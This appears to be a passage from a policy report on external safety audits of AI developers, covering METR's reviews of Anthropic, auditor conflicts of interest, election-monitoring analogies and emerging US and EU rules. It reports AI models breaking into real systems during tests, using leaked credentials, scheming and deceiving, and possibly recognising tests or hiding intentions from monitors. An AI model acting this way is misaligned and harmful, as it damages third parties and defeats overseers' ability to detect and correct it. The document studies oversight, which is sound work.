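The complaints imply opposite biases. An evaluator who shares effective altruists' fears might exaggerate the danger, while one with a spouse or former colleagues at a developer might play it down. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR accepted that the risk was low but found much of the company's evidence for this unconvincing, which doesn't fit either bias neatly. METR could still be biased, since the two biases could partly cancel out, but to show this critics would need to point to a judgement it got wrong.

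The reply that the field is small is reasonable for now. A rule as strict as India's would have to specify whether a seat on a foundation's board counts as a tie and how long former employees must wait before auditing the developer. Strict limits could exclude many of the few people able to do the work. METR's reported answers covered its funding and the date of one appointment. METR could go further by publishing with each report a list of its staff members' family, financial and employment ties to the developer. Readers could then judge the ties, and critics could no longer present each one as a discovery.

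The suggested alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would look hard for faults but would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few developers would want to show a competitor anything valuable.

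Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, had a more basic objection to the voluntary schemes themselves. He told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill.

### A board with a single funder

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has had a conflict of interest for years. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, and it chose many of the Board's first members. The Board now recruits its own members, and its decisions on individual cases bind Meta, although its broader recommendations do not.

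In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member writes that the funding has not compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer a fund supported by the whole industry. A member is not a neutral judge of this, but the Board does overrule Meta. For example, it reversed Meta's removal of an anti-scam video that the Taiwanese authorities had posted.

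Like the Board, an AI auditor could be funded through a trust and have the power to choose its own members. But a developer might not be as relaxed about the results as Meta is, because restoring a video barely affects Meta, while delaying a model could do a developer serious harm. Meta also has no rival board to turn to, so the Board can't win business by being lenient.

### If developers can shop for auditors

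Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies hire their own auditors, so more developers may soon be choosing among them. Shopping around for an auditor can make audits less reliable even if every auditor is honest.

With the same invented numbers as before, a single audit catches 80 per cent of high-risk developers, and about 9 per cent of developers with a favourable report pose a high risk. Suppose instead that each developer can privately consult up to three auditors, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publish only a favourable report. The chance that all three flag a high-risk developer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. About 15 of the 30 high-risk developers in every 100 therefore get at least one favourable report, as do almost all of the other 70. The share of developers with a favourable report that pose a high risk nearly doubles,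 to about 17 per cent. Announcing every audit in advance would prevent this too.

Sceptics would expect developers to go further and seek out auditors known to be lenient. A developer could also hire a lenient auditor alongside a strict one, so that a milder verdict would accompany any harsh one. Azerbaijan's government had more than 20 observer groups at its 2013 election. Morrison and colleagues say people saw this as an attempt to dilute the OSCE's criticism.

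Strict auditors can do well only if readers know which auditors are strict. Hiring one may then be the most convincing way for a safe developer to prove itself. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But Sunn Bush and colleagues cite a study in Tunisia in which observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, did more for an election's credibility than better-qualified observers from the European Union and the United States.

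A developer that wants to know its faults but keep them private would have reason to hire a demanding auditor to find them in confidence and a more lenient one to write the public report.

People who compare audits to accounting expect the same auditor to behave differently depending on who hires and pays it. The Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems did behave differently, so the accounting view has the best evidence of the four on selection and payment. The same experiment also supports the sceptics' description of what happens before anyone changes the rules.

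Records of who gets rehired would help settle the question for AI. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October 2026, five months after METR published a critical review, which counts against the sceptics. But this is only one case, and dismissing METR would attract more attention than dismissing any other evaluator. Accenture will be a more revealing test, because Anthropic pays it and fewer people would notice if the contract lapsed. If Accenture published serious criticism and Anthropic renewed the contract on equal or better terms, that would be good evidence for the hopeful view.

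Rehiring could also mislead, since a developer might drop a critical auditor for slow or careless work, and a lenient auditor might win clients by being cheap. Identifying the lenient auditors would require rechecking a sample of the audits. Another method would be to compare auditors who depend on the developer's money with auditors who don't. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that did this for credit ratings. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

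These comparisons need a public list of every audit, including those that ended early, and several years of results. If lenient auditors kept gaining clients while equally competent auditors who criticized developers lost them, developers should not be choosing their own auditors. Gujarat's audit system was 13 years old when the experiment began, and an auditor there could still get work by selling a clean report for less than it would cost to take the measurements.

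## What follows an unfavourable finding, and whether binding rules come next

A developer can give a strict auditor access, let it publish freely, and then ignore its findings. The easiest response to criticism is to reword a claim. Gathering new evidence is harder, changing how models are trained or monitored is harder still, and holding back a model that is ready to sell is usually the hardest.

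The four views differ on how much a developer will do without a law. Sceptics expect it only to improve its wording. A developer that wants the truth for itself should also repair faults. On the hopeful view, an audit should sometimes lead a developer to give up a release, but people who prefer the accounting model doubt that this will happen regularly until a law requires it.

### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

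METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents between August 2025 and May 2026 and graded its objections by severity. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the document's main conclusion, whereas a critical issue would make METR reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three documents.

Anthropic argued in its pilot sabotage risk report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in a draft written before Anthropic revised its report. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had probably dealt with more of the old ones than the drop in the totals.

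A question from METR also led Anthropic to re-examine a claim about its own training. Rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for another model.

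The second document covered possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026, received a revised report six days later, and then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. It had objected that Anthropic's central argument considered only misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although misalignment could also arise at other stages. It had also asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims.

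Anthropic could meet those objections by rewriting, but others required new experiments. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, which weakened the evidence that it behaved well. METR also wanted Anthropic to increase its monitoring coverage of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent to nearly 100. The March review still included both points.

The third review, in May, was the harshest. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

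Three of the 16 at first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the company for going back only to employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Those employees might have felt pressed to change their answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The lowest probability option was "under 50 per cent", so an answer from an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have counted as reassuring evidence.

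METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue, but it did not change its verdict.

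| METR's review | What Anthropic revised | What METR still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Passages on training pressure; more detail on how the models differed | Whether tests would expose a model that recognised them |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The argument about where misalignment comes from; the abilities that sabotage requires | The same weakness in the tests; the use of a staff survey to show that abilities were limited |
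| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | The count of survey answers and one missing word (both expected at the time of the review) | The survey's design; the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it |

The last dispute in the table turned out to matter. By August, Anthropic was telling the public how much AI was speeding up its research, and in November METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR's criticism may have encouraged Anthropic to address the speed of research directly, but it can't be the only reason, because the company was already monitoring for signs of acceleration in February.

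The number of issues an auditor reports can fall without the risk falling. A developer could show an auditor a draft privately and fix the embarrassing passages before publication, so that readers see a review with few complaints. METR guarded against this in 2026 by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised documents, and by recommending that readers refer to the review of the original.

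These reviews came too late to affect a release. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks by March, and METR counted those weeks without a major incident as evidence that the risk was low. By the time of the May review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither its February report nor the review covered. An auditor who needs evidence from public use to feel confident about a model can't offer the same confidence before its release.

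The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's earlier complaints about overconfidence may have contributed, but newer models' greater abilities may have too.

The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a role in choosing the board, can also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and says that it should next time. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, but under an agreement with the company. Had the trust requested a review, the request would at least have come from people whose job is to check the management.

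### Incidents and repairs

METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring. This was more than a change of wording, and it is what we would expect from a developer that wants to know its own faults.

The public learned of Anthropic's most serious known failures of 2026 mainly from Anthropic itself. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to work in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

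An audit helped to uncover a fourth incident before the auditors had reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents, but the search missed some in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. These included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Companies also find mistakes while preparing their accounts for an auditor, so counting only an auditor's published findings will understate what an audit achieves.

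Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic altered the Mythos 5 transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

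This admission was damaging because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, new monitors, and stricter requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards. In a recreation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, the model committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that these results may not carry over to real situations.

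METR's investigation should show whether outsiders accept this account. The agreement announced in September gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, but a delay of a few weeks is not suspicious in an investigation of this size. If the report never appeared, or didn't say whether Anthropic's explanation was right, sceptics would have a much stronger case than any redaction has given them so far.

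Anthropic disclosed another failure in its August risk report. The Next Web says that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

These disclosures don't fit easily with either the hopeful or the sceptical view of audits. Hopeful observers expect audits to reveal what developers would rather hide, but Anthropic published this information itself. Sceptics have to explain why it did so, since a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have. Anthropic may have disclosed the break-ins partly because the victims would have found out anyway. It had less obvious reason to publish the failure of its filters, unless it expected an auditor or an employee to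 bring it up.

### Whether an audit has ever stopped a release

No external audit is publicly known to have made a developer cancel a frontier model's release. The closest case may be Apollo Research's 2025 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release this version, even internally, after finding how readily it schemed and deceived. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. It attributed the behaviour largely to a fault in the early version, which it said it had mostly fixed, and released a later version.

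In this case, the auditor gave the most unfavourable advice possible and the developer published it. But Apollo had tested an unfinished model, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up a product. Accepting the same advice about the final version a week before launch would have been much harder. Anthropic also relied on its own judgement that the repair had worked, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

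On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

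In less than three weeks, the government had harmed Anthropic more than any published audit has. It had what Levitsky and Way call leverage, which METR lacks. But a government can use export controls without showing the public any evidence about a model's safety, and it can restore a model with just as little explanation. Officials could abuse this power against a company they dislike, and might never use it against one whose models they depend on.

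An auditor such as METR can explain in public why a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release, while the Commerce Department has shown that it can stop one. A law that tied the government's power to auditors' evidence would make both more useful, because the government would have to give reasons that others could check, and a developer could no longer treat an unfavourable finding as only advice.

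### What happens when flawed elections are repeated

Supporters of voluntary audits often hope that they will lead to something better as auditors gain experience, companies get used to being examined, and legislators eventually make audits compulsory. Political scientists have tested a similar hope about elections.

Staffan Lindberg, who later founded the V-Dem Institute, made the optimistic case in *Democracy and Elections in Africa* (2006), a study of 232 elections in 44 countries between 1989 and 2003. He found that civil liberties tended to improve as countries held successive multiparty elections, even when the elections were flawed. In his account, each election makes these gains harder to reverse because people learn by taking part. Voters come to expect a choice, activists and journalists learn to watch the authorities, and judges and officials grow used to treating the opposition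 as legitimate.

Other researchers doubted that this was generally true. Jennifer McCoy and Jonathan Hartlyn found little sign of it in Latin America. Matthijs Bogaards reviewed the African cases in *Reexamining African Elections* (2013) and disputed that a series of flawed elections had usually turned authoritarian regimes into democracies. The countries that kept holding elections may also have differed from the start, since a ruler who faces strong courts or an organised opposition will find it harder to cancel the next vote. And many of Lindberg's elections took place just after the Cold War, when foreign donors were pressing African governments to open up. A later global study that Lindberg co-wrote linked repeated elections to wider freedoms, but more strongly in some periods and regions than in others.

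In *Autocratic Elections* (2017), Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig offered a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results by separating the event of an election from the practice of holding elections. They studied 259 autocracies between 1946 and 2008 and found that a regime was more likely to collapse around the time of an election, when its opponents had a common date on which to act, but that this danger did not last. They also found some weaker evidence that holding elections made regimes more stable over the longer run, which they attributed to rulers gaining better means of co-optation and repression.

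An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose a regime without elections has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, which gives it about a 77 per cent chance of surviving five years. A second regime holds an election every fifth year. Holding elections raises its chance of falling to 9 per cent in the election year but lowers it to 3 per cent in each of the other four, so its chance of surviving all five years is about 81 per cent. The ruler is better off holding elections, even though the election year is the most dangerous.

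A developer would be most vulnerable in the days after an auditor publishes, when journalists, legislators and employees can demand a response together. Between audits, the developer learns what auditors look for, builds friendly relations with them, and can point to the next audit whenever somebody asks for a law. A series of audits could therefore put a company under pressure several times and still make binding rules less likely.

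METR's terms have improved since its first work under complete secrecy, as one would expect from Lindberg's theory. But each gain still requires a company's agreement, whereas African courts and voters could sometimes make gains without the ruler's approval. Three years of audits are also too few to tell whether voluntary audits will lead to a law or take the place of one.

### The White House Accord

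In the United States, the latest step has been a promise. On 29 September 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It contained four commitments and no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the six signatories agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

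| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own for those controls, and try to have an independent committee of its board check compliance |

The Accord could bring auditors into companies that have had few. Nvidia and SpaceX, for example, did not take part in METR's assessment of four developers and now have to find an auditor within weeks. The deadlines are public, so a company that misses one will probably have to explain itself to journalists and to a government that buys its products.

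The Accord sets very few requirements for the audits. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the listed commitments gives auditors a right to see particular evidence or to publish. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they need to have their own standards for the auditors to check against. A company could keep this part of its promise by hiring a lenient firm on 31 December, even if it never released the findings.

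Sceptics can point to the Accord as a clear example of an imitative institution, one that has the form of oversight while the overseen party sets its terms. But the Accord is only a few months old, and its supporters can reply that governments often begin with promises because they can get them quickly. The first audits will be better evidence than the Accord's text. If the six companies choose demanding auditors and publish the results without being required to, the sceptics will have been too pessimistic. If most of them publish nothing, the Accord will have made audits more common without telling the public much more about AI.

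### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer that used no outside evaluator could apparently comply by reporting that fact.

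California's SB 1047, the earlier bill that Amodei had warned against making too prescriptive, would have gone further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It reached the governor before most of the voluntary audits in this record had taken place, and he vetoed it in 2024. The law California passed a year later did not include the audit requirement.

New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The act relies on similar disclosures and is due to take effect in January 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats both laws as transparency measures meant to gather evidence for stricter rules later.

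The EU goes further. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to independent evaluation of their riskiest models, unless they can find no qualified evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company still picks the evaluator, but the European Commission has its own power to demand access.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that did not. It had not become law by early December 2026. Hawley also chaired the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents at which METR's president, Chris Painter, said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).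 Auditors can supply those facts, but the audits of 2026 did not inspire the bill, because Hawley had proposed it a year before the hearing.

### Amodei's call for compulsory testing

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model or reverse its release if it judged the risks unacceptable in light of the tests. Amodei wanted this power limited to these four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

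Anthropic has asked for a law under which it could lose a product after a bad audit result. Sceptics had predicted that developers would instead cite voluntary audits as a reason not to legislate. Amodei says his position has changed since 2024 because the risks were then too unclear for anyone to write good rules, and have since become clear. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised it substantial financial backing.

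Anthropic may also benefit from such a law. It already pays for extensive testing, and a compulsory system would impose similar costs on rivals that do less. A company that helps write the rules may also shape them to suit itself, much as Fidesz redesigned Hungary's electoral system. These are reasons to read the proposal's details closely, though they don't make it a bad proposal.

One of those details is who would do the testing. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but in the essay he does not say who would choose among them. A law that licensed AI auditors but let developers pick among them could repeat the mistake in Gujarat, where the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest.

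### The law that would settle the argument

A new law could take control of audits away from developers or make their control official. It would take control away if someone else appointed the auditor, the auditor could demand evidence the company preferred to withhold, and a regulator had to respond to an unfavourable report. On the accounting view, audits would then improve within a year or two, including at companies that had opposed the law.

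A law could instead treat an audit by a firm of the developer's choosing as proof of compliance. Today a favourable report from a lenient auditor may reassure the public, but it does not stop a court or regulator from asking further questions. Under such a law, it could, which would make the law worse than the present arrangement in that respect. Legislators who wanted to act quickly might still find this option attractive because the Accord's auditors will already be in place.

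Most real laws will probably fall between the two, so how a government uses its powers will matter as much as the text of the law. The EU may provide an early case. A developer would clearly lose some control if the Commission demanded access to a model that the developer's own evaluator had passed, found a serious fault and made the developer fix it. But the power to demand access would constrain developers very little if the Commission accepted every favourable evaluation for years without checking any.
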